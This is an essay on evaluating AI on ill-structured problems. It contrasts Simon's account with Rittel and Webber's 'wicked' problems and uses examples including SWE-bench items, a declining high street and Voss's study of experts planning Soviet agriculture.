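# Evaluating AI on ill-structured problems without fixed goals or answers

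## What makes a problem ill-structured, and what a benchmark needs

An ill-structured problem, which some writers call "ill-defined", lacks a settled goal, a complete list of options or an agreed test of success, so part of solving it is deciding what the problem is. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied such problems since the 1960s, and they now matter in practice to people who test artificial intelligence (AI). These testers rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Scoring is easy when everyone agrees what a right answer looks like, but there is no such agreement for a good deal of the work that people would like to hand to AI.

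SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 items made from faults in open-source Python software. One item comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, whose rule for checking usernames once accepted names that ended in an invisible line break. The repair changes the symbol at the end of a text pattern. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each item comes with tests that fail on the faulty code and pass once the fault is fixed, and with further tests that check for damage to the rest of the program.

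Suppose a town council has to decide what to do about a declining high street with empty shops. City AM's *Getting rid of business rates won’t fix Britain’s high streets* gives the average British city centre's vacancy rate as 13 per cent. The council has some money and some powers, but it has no equivalent of a software test that passes once the problem is fixed.

Framing means deciding what the problem is, including which goals, facts and constraints count. Other people had already framed the Django fault. Somebody noticed that the line break got through, and the maintainers agreed that it was a fault. Noticing it was a small case of problem finding, which means discovering or formulating a problem that nobody has posed. In the high street problem, most of the work is framing. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called planning problems of this sort "wicked", meaning that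 they have no definitive formulation, no stopping rule and no true-or-false solutions.

### Simon's six requirements

A well-structured problem has a definite test for solutions and a problem space that somebody can write down in advance. The problem space consists of the states a solver can consider, the moves between them, and the start and goal states. A problem that lacks one or more of these features is ill-structured. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, drew up a longer list. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gave six requirements, which in plain words are these:

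1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. A problem space can hold the starting state, the goal state and every other state that the solver might reach or consider.
3. It can also hold the moves from one state to the next, including moves that the solver might think about but could not legally make.
4. Anything the solver can learn about the problem fits into a problem space too.
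5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's account of what each action will do is completely accurate.
6. All of this holds in practice, with an amount of computing and searching that somebody could really carry out.

Simon thought a formal definition was impossible and treated how ill-structured a problem is as a matter of degree, so the list is better used as a checklist than as a pass/fail test.

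The Django fault has a definite test, which is to run the code. For high streets, the test is still disputed or missing. A written question in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Retail Trade* (2026), asked how the British government would measure the economic impact of its High Streets Strategy. The minister replied that the strategy had at least £150 million in funding and that the evaluation approach would follow "in due course". A street could fill every unit and still be a failure to the people who live near it, because they may object to the businesses that move in, so the vacancy rate is an obvious candidate but not a sufficient test. In *what the government is doing to improve your high streets* (2026), MHCLG, the ministry responsible for local government, promises councils the power to refuse new vape shops and gambling premises where residents strongly object.

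In the software repair, a state is a version of the program's files, a move is an edit, and the goal state is any version that passes the tests. There are vastly many possible edits, but anyone can say what one is. A House of Lords committee that studied high streets had, in effect, to ask what the goal state was. One of its three main questions, as a member recalled in Parallel Parliament's *High Streets (Built Environment Committee Report) Debate* (2025), was "What makes a resilient and thriving high street?" The list of possible moves is also open-ended. Restaurant Online's *Government reveals £210m package to revive struggling high streets* (2026) describes money for turning vacant shops, pubs and clubs into shared workspaces, cafes and community hubs, and any councillor could add a clinic or a block of flats. Even the legal moves can change, because councils that lacked the power to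 turn away a vape shop could campaign for it.

Framing matters most for the requirement about knowledge. Whatever a programmer learns about the username fault (which file holds the pattern, what the final symbol matches) fits within the space of files and edits, but a new fact about the high street can change which space a council should search. City AM lists the usual explanations for empty shops: business rates (a tax on commercial premises), other taxes, online shopping and the after-effects of Covid-19. *Checking out* (2025), a report by the urban economics think tank Centre for Cities, instead emphasises local incomes. Hull and Reading have catchments of similar size, but average incomes in Reading are around 25 per cent higher and its vacancy rate is more than four percentage points lower. Two cities are too few to establish cause, and Reading also has commuters who bring home London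 wages. Still, if the report is right, a council that started with a map of empty shopfronts should instead be looking at wages and at firms that sell outside the town.

As for accuracy, the programmer can run the altered code and watch what happens, while a council has to guess. Experience elsewhere may not help much. A University College London researcher told a Lords inquiry, in evidence that UK Parliament published, that the factors behind high-street decline varied quite a lot even among former mining villages in County Durham. The practicability requirement is then hard to apply. No amount of computing will tell a council whether residents would use a community hub if the council cannot say what counts as using it well, and some of the relevant facts will exist only after the hub has opened.

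### What goes into a benchmark item

Many current benchmarks test AI agents, meaning language models that work through a task in steps and use software tools on the way. An item in such a benchmark has four basic parts: instructions, an environment to work in, a set of permitted tools, and a scorer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, write the item more fully as a list of six things:

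item = (instruction, starting workspace, tools, required outputs, scorer, time limit)

The required outputs form a kind of contract, in which each entry gives a place where a file must appear and a check that returns 1 if the file is valid and 0 if not. The product of these results is 1 only if every file exists and passes. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) uses a similar scheme with a target final state, a scoring rubric and a program that verifies the result. The agent sees only the prompt and the starting environment, so that it cannot look up the answer.

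These parts meet Simon's requirements almost one for one. The table lists them beside the choices someone would have to make to turn the high street problem into a benchmark item.

| Part of the item | Requirement it supplies | What the writer of a high-street item would have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | A definite test | The measure that counts, such as the vacancy rate after two years |
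| Instructions and required outputs | The goal state | Fuller shops, higher incomes or something else, and the form of the answer |
| Starting workspace | The starting state and much of the available knowledge | Which facts about the town go into the folder |
| Permitted tools | The moves | What the council may do, and whether it may lobby for new powers |
| Environment | Predictable effects of each move | How shoppers and landlords respond |
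| Time limit | Practicable effort | How long the agent may work |

Some benchmark designers use notation very close to Simon's. *OmniaBench* (2026) describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a starting state drawn from a known distribution. The agent observes the state only partially, so its picture of the environment may well be wrong, but the environment does exactly what its program specifies. Simon likewise observed that an early program for moving toy blocks had complete and accurate information about them because they existed only inside the computer. Designers have good reason to want this kind of environment. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends freezing the environment when the benchmark is released and avoiding websites that keep changing,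 since otherwise nobody can reproduce the scores.

So whoever writes the item has usually framed the problem before the agent starts, as with the username fault. Researchers build SWE-bench items from faults that programmers have already resolved, together with the code changes that resolved them. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, points out that such fault reports and code changes often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. In those exchanges, people argued over what was wrong and what would count as right, but the item includes only the result. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, a 2025 taxonomy of problems, puts policy recommendations at the ill-structured end of its range and code debugging in the middle, because debugging normally includes working out what the fault is. A report that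 already names the fault moves the task some way towards the well-structured end.

Task selection also favors well-structured problems. Liu and colleagues assembled 233 tasks from 22 earlier benchmarks, first excluding any task for which they could not define the required outputs or a reliable scorer. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes ill-structured problems. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a wider habit, in which a human usually simplifies an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one before applying AI to it.

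An agent can even lose marks for going beyond the problem as framed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better result for the customer than the task's writers had foreseen.

Benchmarks that supply the framing still test some real problem solving. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell argued that framing can't be the whole difficulty, because people who have solved one puzzle of a given kind still find the next one a problem. So an agent that repairs hundreds of software faults has shown real ability. But much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, as Simon granted, and these benchmarks mostly don't measure that effort.

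### Hard, unsolved, underspecified, ill-structured

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing, and the confusion leads to bad tests.

A hard problem takes a lot of skill or effort, even if somebody already knows the answer. Anthropic describes the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts scattered across the web, as easy to verify but hard to solve. An AI model's time horizon is one measure of how hard a task it can manage. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

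An unsolved problem can still have a definite goal. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, but mathematicians knew which statement they were trying to prove. In formal logic, a proof checker can test any candidate proof mechanically. Simon cautioned that finding a difficult proof often means borrowing an analogy or a technique from outside the original problem space. The problem then fails the requirement about knowledge, even though the test for a proof stays definite.

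An underspecified task has instructions that omit or blur something needed for success, though someone knows the intended result. SWE-bench Verified includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for doing algebra. The original code change repaired three faults in one function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often repair the described fault and still fail. OpenAI examined 138 items that one of its models did not solve consistently and found that 18.8 per cent had tests for functionality that the description did not mention. Once someone notices such a gap, they can fix it by adding the missing information to the description.

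The high street problem is ill-structured because no one knows an intended result that could be added to its description. A council could question every resident, trader and minister without finding one. Ill-structured problems need not be hard. Deciding how to spend a free Saturday fails several of Simon's requirements for a well-structured problem, but few people find it difficult.

Definitions in current AI research tend to conflate the last two properties. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) defines an ill-defined task as one whose goals, constraints or criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective. Its main example is following a long list of instructions at once. Clearer instructions would remove some of that difficulty, but they would not resolve a dispute over what a town centre is for.

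### Grading without an answer key

When no program can check the answer, testers usually use a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. The grader may be a person or a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues use, people write the rubric for each task, the judge scores each criterion, and a formula combines the scores using weights chosen in advance. Choosing the criteria and weights is another way of framing the problem. The judges also make mistakes. An audit of Liu and colleagues' benchmark cancelled 143 positive scores that the evidence did not support, some of them for runs that had produced nothing. Zhou and Shbita report that on one instruction-following benchmark, running the same judge again on the same outputs could shift the score by up to 2 per cent.

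Inter-rater agreement is how consistently independent judges give the same work the same grade. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict on a good task, and that a task needs rewriting if they don't. This is good advice for a software repair, but a tester who applied it to the high street would remove disagreement that is part of the problem. High agreement can be hard to get even for code. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks, human engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while a review led by AI agents marked 200.

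A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Zhou and Shbita tried a program that answered every instruction with the same meaningless string of letters. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, a popular test of instruction following, against 19.72 for GPT-2, an early language model. In a test of airline customer service, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 per cent of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. They distinguish outcome validity, which requires that a good score indicates success at the task, from task validity, which requires that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability in question. If an item presents a problem that has already been framed, it may satisfy both conditions as a test of repair work, but it lacks task validity as a test of framing, because an agent that cannot frame a problem could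 still pass.

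## How Simon differed from Rittel and Webber on design and planning

To test framing, a tester needs some idea of how people frame problems. Two papers from 1973 give different accounts of this. Simon analysed an architect designing a house and concluded that AI could handle such work without any new kind of process. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, analysed social planning and concluded that the search for a scientific basis for it was bound to fail. The three authors agreed on more than those conclusions suggest, but Simon disagreed with Rittel and Webber about where a problem's missing structure comes from.

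### Designing a house

Simon considered an architect who designs a house from scratch, since using a standard plan would be a fairly well-structured task. The client has mentioned the size of the family and a budget, which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Nobody has a definite test for the finished design, and nobody could list in advance every structure and material the architect might consider, which for Simon included geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. The architect also can't predict exactly how the building will behave. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, presumably unintentionally. The task falls short on all six requirements for a well-structured problem.

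To explain how people solve ill-structured problems, Simon turned to Walter Reitman's study of a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in turn. Reitman used the word "constraint" for anything that helps to define a problem. The composer began with hardly any constraints except that the piece had to be a fugue, which left most things unspecified. Other constraints emerged as the composer broke the piece into parts. In the passage Simon quotes, a fugue breaks down into an exposition, a development and a conclusion. The exposition then breaks down into thematic material and countermaterial, much as a sentence breaks down into a subject and a predicate.

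Simon broke up the house in the same way. "House" becomes a floor plan and a structure, the structure becomes supports, roofing, outer covering and utilities, and the utilities become plumbing, heating and wiring. On reaching each part, the architect remembers requirements that nobody had mentioned. For the heating, the architect recalls (or looks up) that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit and that the coldest weather to expect is −5. A handbook also says that each square foot of outer covering lets through *k* BTU, a unit of heat, per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. The rest is arithmetic:

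heat lost per hour = *k* × area × (70 − (−5)) = 75 × *k* × area

A heating system fails if it cannot replace that much heat, so "design a house" has for the moment become a problem with a definite test.

Simon drew this as a system that alternates between two activities, solving and remembering:

1. A problem solver works within the immediate problem space, which holds the current goals, constraints and specifications, along with ways of generating alternatives.
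2. A second mechanism recognises something familiar in that space, or in a drawing or model of the house.
3. It retrieves related information from long-term memory, such as a new constraint, a new subgoal or another kind of alternative.
4. The new information changes the problem space, and the solver carries on with the altered problem.

The alternation occurs because the solver can take in only a few items at a time, so most of what the architect knows is irrelevant at any given moment. Gathering all the relevant knowledge at the start wouldn't help much, because the solver would still have to find each piece when it needed it. Simon therefore called the task well structured in the small and ill structured in the large.

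Simon thought the same about chess. A player can treat the choice of one move as a well-structured problem, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing what the player has to solve. A robot in a real room also has to keep revising its picture of the problem, but much of its new information comes from its sensors rather than from memory.

### Lost requirements and the battleship

Simon conceded that this way of working has characteristic failures. An architect who solves one piece at a time may neglect how the pieces interact. The architect may also forget the reasons for an earlier decision and undo it with a later one. The finished design may then pass every test the architect thinks to apply at the end, yet break a requirement it met at an earlier stage. The architect may never think of some requirements.

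Training reduces the danger, because architects learn to divide a job into parts that depend on one another as little as possible and to settle a few general matters early, such as the style. The order of the steps still affects the result. An architect who starts with the facade will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the arrangement of the rooms, even if neither deliberately chose a different style.

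Organisations deal with the danger by consulting people. Simon quotes a 1923 account by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant outlined the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. The Director of Naval Construction drew up alternative schemes with estimates of size and cost. Once the Sea Lords had agreed on the general design, the engineers settled the machinery and funnels with the ordnance department, which had to place its guns and magazines. Other departments then added torpedoes, electric lighting, boats, anchors and wireless. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details. In Simon's reading, these experts served as the memory, so asking the signals department about wireless did the same job as an architect recalling a fact about heating. Each department had a fairly well-structured task, although the process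 as a whole met none of the six requirements.

Murray thought the most difficult stage came near the end, when requirements overlapped and the ship could not have the best of everything. The departments then held round-table conferences to look for "the compromises which will least impair the value of the ship". They could do this because they broadly agreed on what a battleship was for, and because a board had the authority to approve the result. Nobody involved thought the country should spend the money on something else. The example supports Simon's claim that specialists can supply much of the missing structure, but it also depends on considerable agreement about goals.

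Simon concluded that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in the size of the knowledge base. He therefore expected methods that already worked on large, apparently well-structured problems to extend to ill-structured ones without "qualitatively new components". He pointed to an early chess program that proposed moves when it recognised features of the position, such as a threat to the king's safety. He and J. R. Hayes had also built a program that translated simple problem instructions in English into a form that a problem-solving program could use. He thought the main thing missing from the programs of the time was a very large memory whose contents could keep changing the problem space.

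Simon cautioned that building such memories might reveal difficulties nobody could yet anticipate. He also noted that a solver fits new information into the formats it already has, which tends to preserve the existing formulation of a problem. This is a serious weakness when framing a problem. The council in the high street example might learn that local incomes are low and treat this as another reason to subsidise shops, when it should be asking whether shops are the problem.

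### Planning for a divided public

Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning, both at Berkeley. They were writing when Americans were protesting against highways, urban renewal projects and the professionals responsible for them. Rittel and Webber suggested that the professions had already dealt with the problems people largely agreed on, such as paving streets and piping in clean water, leaving difficult questions about who gained and who lost.

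Rittel and Webber called a problem "tame" if its mission is clear and people can tell whether they have solved it. Their examples were solving an equation, finding the structure of an unknown chemical compound and reaching checkmate in five moves. The chess example doesn't contradict Simon, because checkmate in five is chess in the small. Wicked problems lack both features. They thought nearly all public policy issues were wicked, including where to put a freeway and how to adjust a tax rate. They used "wicked" to mean malignant or tricky, not immoral, but they did think it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as tame.

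Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. The table groups them by what a test writer would lack because of each one, with their original numbers in brackets.

| What the tester would lack | Properties of a wicked problem |
|---|---|
| A fixed question | It has no definitive formulation (1). It can be a symptom of another problem (8). People can explain it in many ways, and their choice of explanation determines the remedy (9). |
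| A stopping point | No rule says when the work is done (2). There is no immediate or ultimate test of a solution (4). |
| A correct answer | Solutions are good or bad, and not true or false (3). Nobody can list all the possible solutions or permissible moves (6). |
| A repeatable trial | Every attempt has lasting consequences (5). Each problem is essentially unique (7). The planner has no right to be wrong (10). |

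Poverty was Rittel and Webber's main example of a problem without a fixed question. A planner might attribute it to a weak economy, poor schooling or bad health, and each diagnosis suggests a remedy. If mental health services are inadequate, the remedy is to improve them, and if they lack community centres, the remedy is to build some. A planner therefore can't collect all the information before considering solutions, because the information needed depends on which remedies the planner has in mind. The planner must also choose the level at which to attack the problem. Street crime may be a symptom of poor opportunities or general moral decay, but a police chief asked about police problems will probably request better hardware. Small improvements at too low a level can do harm. Computerising an office's routine work, for example, may cut its costs but make the office harder to reorganise.

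Evidence may not settle which explanation is right. Suppose city officials blame street crime on a shortage of police and hire more officers. Arrests go up, and offences rise slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. Supporters of the policy can point to the arrests. If critics point to the offences, supporters can reply that crime would have risen faster without the new officers, that an unusual number of criminals moved in, or that it is too soon to tell. Rittel and Webber thought no decisive test was possible, since nobody can run the same city again without the extra police.

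Planners stop working on a problem when they run out of time, money or patience. A plan's consequences continue after that, and later harm may outweigh an early success. A tester who scores a high-street plan by the vacancy rate after two years has chosen the date as well as the measure, and a different date might reverse the result.

Many people are entitled to judge whether a plan is correct, but none of them has the power to set the rules for judging it. The range of possible answers is also open. For street crime, Rittel and Webber suggested possible answers such as disarming the police, repealing some of the laws that define crimes, or giving free loot to would-be thieves. No rules exclude the sillier ideas, so someone has to use judgement.

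Repeated trials are hard because a city cannot easily undo a freeway it built to see how it works. Pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. Experience from elsewhere may mislead, since a subway design that suits San Francisco could fail in a city with different commuting habits. Planners are also answerable for the harm they do, while scientists are not blamed for proposing hypotheses that turn out to be false.

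Rittel and Webber also pointed out that before an optimisation method can start, somebody has to define the possible solutions, the constraints and the measure of performance. They called this the wicked part of the problem and thought it probably mattered more than the search that follows. In a benchmark, the item's writer has already done this part.

### Missing knowledge and disputed values

Simon disagreed with Rittel and Webber about design and planning, but they all thought that designers and planners start without a fully structured problem. Simon wrote that the problems the world presents are best regarded as ill structured, and become well structured only while someone prepares them for a solver. Rittel and Webber likewise thought that people come to understand a problem while working out what to do about it.

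Simon's architect gets the missing structure from memory, handbooks, specialists and models of the building. For Rittel and Webber, much of that structure depends on whose interests should count, because "what comprises problem-solution for one is problem-generation for another". They knew of no theory for deciding which group was right, so even a technically skilled expert who chooses between groups is taking part in politics.

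Planning a freeway shows the difference. Engineers can find out about the soil, the traffic and the noise, and a system of Simon's kind could retrieve each fact when the design required it. But suppose the best route for traffic would save thousands of commuters ten minutes a day and require demolishing two hundred homes. Even with perfect forecasts of both effects, planners would still have to decide how many minutes justify the loss of a home. A definite test for the route requires an exchange rate of this kind. The city may have an official one in its compensation rules, but residents can dispute it.

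Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, separate these two sources of difficulty. One is how certain the relevant knowledge is, and the other is how far people agree on norms and values. Combining them gives four types of problem:

- structured, with certain knowledge and agreement on values
- moderately structured, with agreement on values but uncertain knowledge
- moderately structured, with certain knowledge but conflict over values
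- unstructured, with neither

Simon's house and battleship fit the second type best. The freeway, once the forecasts are in, belongs to the third.

A similar division recurs across the policy literature. *Beyond 'wicked problems'* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a review of 25 typologies of social problems. The reviewers repeatedly found a distinction between complexity in the system itself and disagreement among the people involved. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), a summary of the same review from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), illustrates this distinction with examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. Allocating hospital resources involved a complicated system but relatively little dispute, so modelling could help a great deal. Policies on remote work were much more disputed, though the system was more manageable, and a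 better model would have done less to settle them.

The two 1973 papers overlap somewhat. Simon's architect makes value judgements too, although one client can usually accept or reject them. An architect's memory holds tastes as well as facts, and Simon remarked that people expect a distinguished architect's client to supply fewer of the constraints. Several of Rittel and Webber's ten properties also come from a lack of knowledge or from expense. Residents who shared every value still couldn't foresee all the effects of a freeway, or remove it cheaply. Better knowledge might reduce those difficulties, but it would leave the conflict of values. The 2017 paper *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* makes a related argument from disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, in which scientific knowledge is central. It concludes that more information is unlikely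 to be enough to resolve such problems.

### Whether design is problem solving

Simon wrote that the architect's problem "soon converts itself through evocation from memory into a well structured problem". Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, objected that Simon had assumed this step, which most needed explaining, and that nothing in the house example shows it happening. He also faulted Simon's logic, since the difficulty of drawing a line between well-structured and ill-structured problems doesn't prove that there is no difference between them.

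Both objections seem right. Simon imagined the architect's process instead of recording a real one, and the thinking-aloud evidence he borrowed came from a single composer. His heating example shows how a remembered fact can create a definite test, but other important parts of a design may not yield one.

Dorst's larger objection is that each step in a design depends on how the designer interpreted the previous one, so two designers with the same brief may end up working on different problems. Drawing partly on an experiment he ran with Nigel Cross, Dorst describes creative design as "coevolution", in which designers develop the problem and the solution together until they find a pair that fits. If so, it is misleading to speak of one design problem that existed from the start.

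He borrows an example from another critic of Simon, Armand Hatchuel. Friends looking for a good film on a Saturday night have a problem to solve. If they decide to have a party instead, they must work out what kind of party it will be and what they need to learn to plan it, and agree on how to decide. A defender of Simon could reply that "party" breaks down into guests, food and music, much as "fugue" breaks down into exposition and development. But friends who begin with the guest list have already chosen what sort of party they want. Simon allows for that choice but doesn't explain what would make it a good one.

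Dorst's alternative treats a design problem as a clash between different ways of thinking, such as those of engineers and of people concerned with appearance. One of his examples is a fixed product that has to be present at one moment and take up no space at another. The designer must redefine the situation so that both demands can be met, and the result counts as a solution only if all the relevant parties recognise it as one. Dorst calls this a fledgling theory. It brings design closer to planning but does not guarantee that an acceptable redefinition exists, and in the freeway case there may be none.

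Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, sided with Simon after more than forty years of further research. He compared how people represent problems, draw on patterns they already know, and search for solutions in ordinary puzzles, puzzles that need a sudden insight, classroom problems and design problems. He concluded that the same principles of information processing apply to every kind of problem, although they work differently when a problem has less structure. This is decent support for Simon's claim about mental processes, but it doesn't answer Rittel and Webber, because people in a planning dispute may use the same mental processes and still want incompatible things.

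### Whether "wicked" is a useful category

Policy scholars have objected to the word "wicked" almost as often as designers have objected to Simon. In *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey surveyed policy experts, who saw few, if any, policy problems as having all the attributes Rittel and Webber listed. This counts against Rittel and Webber's claim that nearly every public policy issue is wicked, at least if a wicked problem must have every attribute. The survey measured only perceptions, though, and Peters and Tarpey still thought the individual attributes useful for understanding a problem. Testers can use the attributes in the same way, because a task that allows repeated trials but has no agreed measure of success needs a different kind of test from one with a clear measure and a single irreversible attempt.

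The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos are harsher in *The wicked, wicked problems*. They regard the list as a vague mixture of truisms and general remarks about decision-making, which can be stretched to cover every social problem or narrowed to cover almost none. They also think it rests on a caricature of science, because natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and have no clear test for a solution, and social scientists have learned to run experiments that Rittel and Webber seemed to rule out. Arrhenius and Roussos cite the field experiments that the economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee used to study ways of alleviating poverty.

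This reply seriously weakens the claim that planners cannot learn by trial and error. A government can test some anti-poverty measures in some villages before extending them to others, though it can't do that with a freeway. But an experiment needs an outcome to measure. If a programme raised incomes and weakened local customs, researchers could measure the size of each effect, but people would still disagree about whether the exchange was worthwhile.

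Other scholars keep the idea of wickedness but treat it as a matter of degree. ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021) summarises a grid devised by John Alford and Brian Head. One side shows whether decision-makers know both the problem and its solution, only the problem, or neither. The other shows whether the people involved share their knowledge and interests, hold different pieces of the knowledge, or also have conflicting interests. The grid therefore has nine kinds of problem, ranging from tame in one corner to wicked in the opposite one. In *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017), Alford and Head also argue that demanding a "solution" to the worst problems sets an impossible standard, and that people should look for progress instead. This is sensible advice for governments, but part of the difficulty remains for a tester, because people who disagree about a town's goals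 may also disagree about what counts as progress towards them.

Turnbull and Hoppe reject the concept of wicked problems. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), they argue that what others call wickedness is mainly political distance between the people inquiring into a problem, and that it becomes severe only when they keep that distance wide enough to prevent even partial answers. In their workshop paper, they add that the same cluster of problems may look unstructured at one time and structured at another. A dominant group can make a problem look settled by suppressing the questions others would ask. So a problem's apparent structure may show a tester who has power as well as what people know.

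*Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* rejects the sliding scale and argues that "wicked" and "tame" name different types of difficulty. However, it places the difference in how people perceive and respond to problems rather than in the problems themselves, a view close to Turnbull and Hoppe's. If this view is right, a benchmark could not consist only of a collection of wicked problems, and would also have to include, or somehow represent, the people who disagree about them.

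### What to expect when testing a machine

Suppose a tester gives a machine a one-line brief for a house, a client to question and a large library. On Simon's account, a capable machine should bring up the right requirements at the right time, such as asking about winter temperatures when it reaches the heating, without a prompt from the tester. Several quite different houses could deserve high marks, so comparing the result with one model design would be a mistake. The tester should also check the finished house against requirements from early in the process. A benchmark that graded the roof, the plumbing and the floor plan separately would miss the coordination failures Simon described, and a machine could do well on every part while producing a bad house.

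Simon's account also predicts that scores on ill-structured work should rise as machines gain relevant knowledge and get better at retrieving it. Today's language models, trained on vast amounts of text, have something like the large memory that he found missing in 1973. But they don't keep it separate from the problem solver, as the system in his diagram does. A model that designed good houses would support his optimism about AI, but it wouldn't show that his diagram was correct.

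Rittel and Webber's account leads to different expectations about the graders. If a machine proposes a route for a freeway, commuters and residents who have read the same evidence may still give the route different marks, so the score will depend on who sits on the panel. The tester could run the plan many times in a simulated city, but the simulation would rely on its programmer's explanation of how the city works, and the score would favour plans based on the same explanation. High agreement among the graders would be hard to interpret, because the answer might be clearly good or the tester might have picked graders with similar interests.

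A tester could find out which account fits a particular task by having a varied panel grade the machine's plan, giving every grader the same additional facts, and asking them to grade it again. If the grades move closer together, much of the missing structure was knowledge, as Simon supposed. If they stay apart, the graders probably disagree about values as well. With the high street, better evidence on local incomes might bring the graders closer on why the shops are empty, but it would do much less to settle whether a street full of vape shops counts as a success.

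## How experts structured the problem of Soviet agriculture

Simon's architect was hypothetical, but in the early 1980s the psychologist James Voss and his colleagues recorded real people working on a policy problem. They asked each participant to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity. They told participants, "You now have the responsibility of increasing crop production," and asked them to explain how they would do it. Schunn and Anderson (1999) reproduce the wording in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*.

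The researchers set the goal of larger harvests and gave participants an official role. They let participants decide why harvests were poor, and specified no budget, deadline or figure for how much more grain would be enough. Nobody could test a plan in practice.

### Four groups thinking aloud

One version of the study compared four groups. The first were political science faculty who specialised in the Soviet Union, and the second were political science faculty who specialised in something else, such as Latin America. The third group came from a chemistry department. The fourth were undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy, who knew something about the subject but had little practice in analysing it.

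Participants talked while they worked, and the researchers analysed transcripts of what they said. Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended this think-aloud method in *Verbal Reports as Data*, arguing that people put into words whatever they are attending to in short-term memory. But talking can also disturb the thinking. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested the method on four dissimilar tasks and found that it generally slowed people down and altered their accuracy in two of the tasks, simple addition and a choice between gambles. When people were asked afterwards instead, they forgot or invented a good deal in all four tasks. Voss's recordings are therefore probably better evidence than later interviews would have been, but a participant might have reasoned differently in silence.

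Voss (1990), in *Das Lösen schlecht strukturierter Probleme*, a review of research on ill-structured problems, describes two layers in the analysis. One traced how the solver managed the problem, for instance by dividing it up. The other traced the solver's arguments, which that management directed. The researchers analyzed the arguments with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which a datum supports a claim, a warrant is the general rule connecting them, and backing supports the warrant. For example, a participant might claim that the ministry should build more grain stores. The datum might be that much of the harvest rots, the warrant that dry grain keeps until people need it, and the backing experience from countries with better storage.

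This kind of coding depends heavily on the coder's judgment. *Toulmin's Model and the Solving of Ill-Structured Problems* (2005) extended the scheme to passages of up to ten paragraphs, so that it could cover an expert's whole line of argument. But the paper also found that datum and backing were sometimes hard to tell apart, and that experts essentially never stated their warrants, although they gave substantial backing. Anyone grading such an answer has to supply the missing warrants, and a grader who doesn't know the subject may get them wrong.

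### Finding the cause before the remedy

The Soviet specialists spent considerable time and effort building a problem representation, which is the solver's own account of what the problem consists of. This is much like framing, except that here the experimenter supplied the goal. According to Voss, the specialists described how the problem had developed, including why earlier attempts to fix it had failed. They listed constraints and either redefined the problem or broke it into parts that were easier to handle. Sometimes they also tried out a possible solution and explained why it might not work. Voss inferred that they did all this to isolate the main causes, though no participant stated that aim.

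The restated problem was usually more general than the original. *Learning to Reason with Economics* (VanSickle, 1992) gives two examples from the study, the misplaced priorities of the political apparatus and inadequate technological development. The undergraduates skipped this stage and quickly named specific difficulties such as too little fertiliser, too few tractors and a harsh climate.

The solutions differed in the same way. One expert answer was to invest more capital in agriculture, which would lead to better transport, a plastics industry, storage and spare parts for tractors. The undergraduates offered separate measures, such as crop rotation, which the specialists generally treated as lower-level problems that a broader solution would solve. The table shows Schunn and Anderson's summary of how the four groups compared.

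| Group | Time spent on the representation | Solutions | Supporting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet specialists | A great deal | Few and abstract | Long chains |
| Other political scientists | A great deal | Few and abstract | Short chains |
| Chemists | Little | Many and more concrete | Short chains |
| Undergraduates | Little | Many and more concrete | Short chains |

An abstract answer isn't automatically a better one. "Invest more" could be an evasion, since a minister would still have to decide what to buy. The specialists went further and worked out what the investment would involve, while the undergraduates generally named some solutions without developing them. In VanSickle's example, an expert who wants more machinery and petroleum-based fertiliser realises that the steel and chemical industries would have to supply them, and that central planners would have to support those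 industries, which is a new and political problem.

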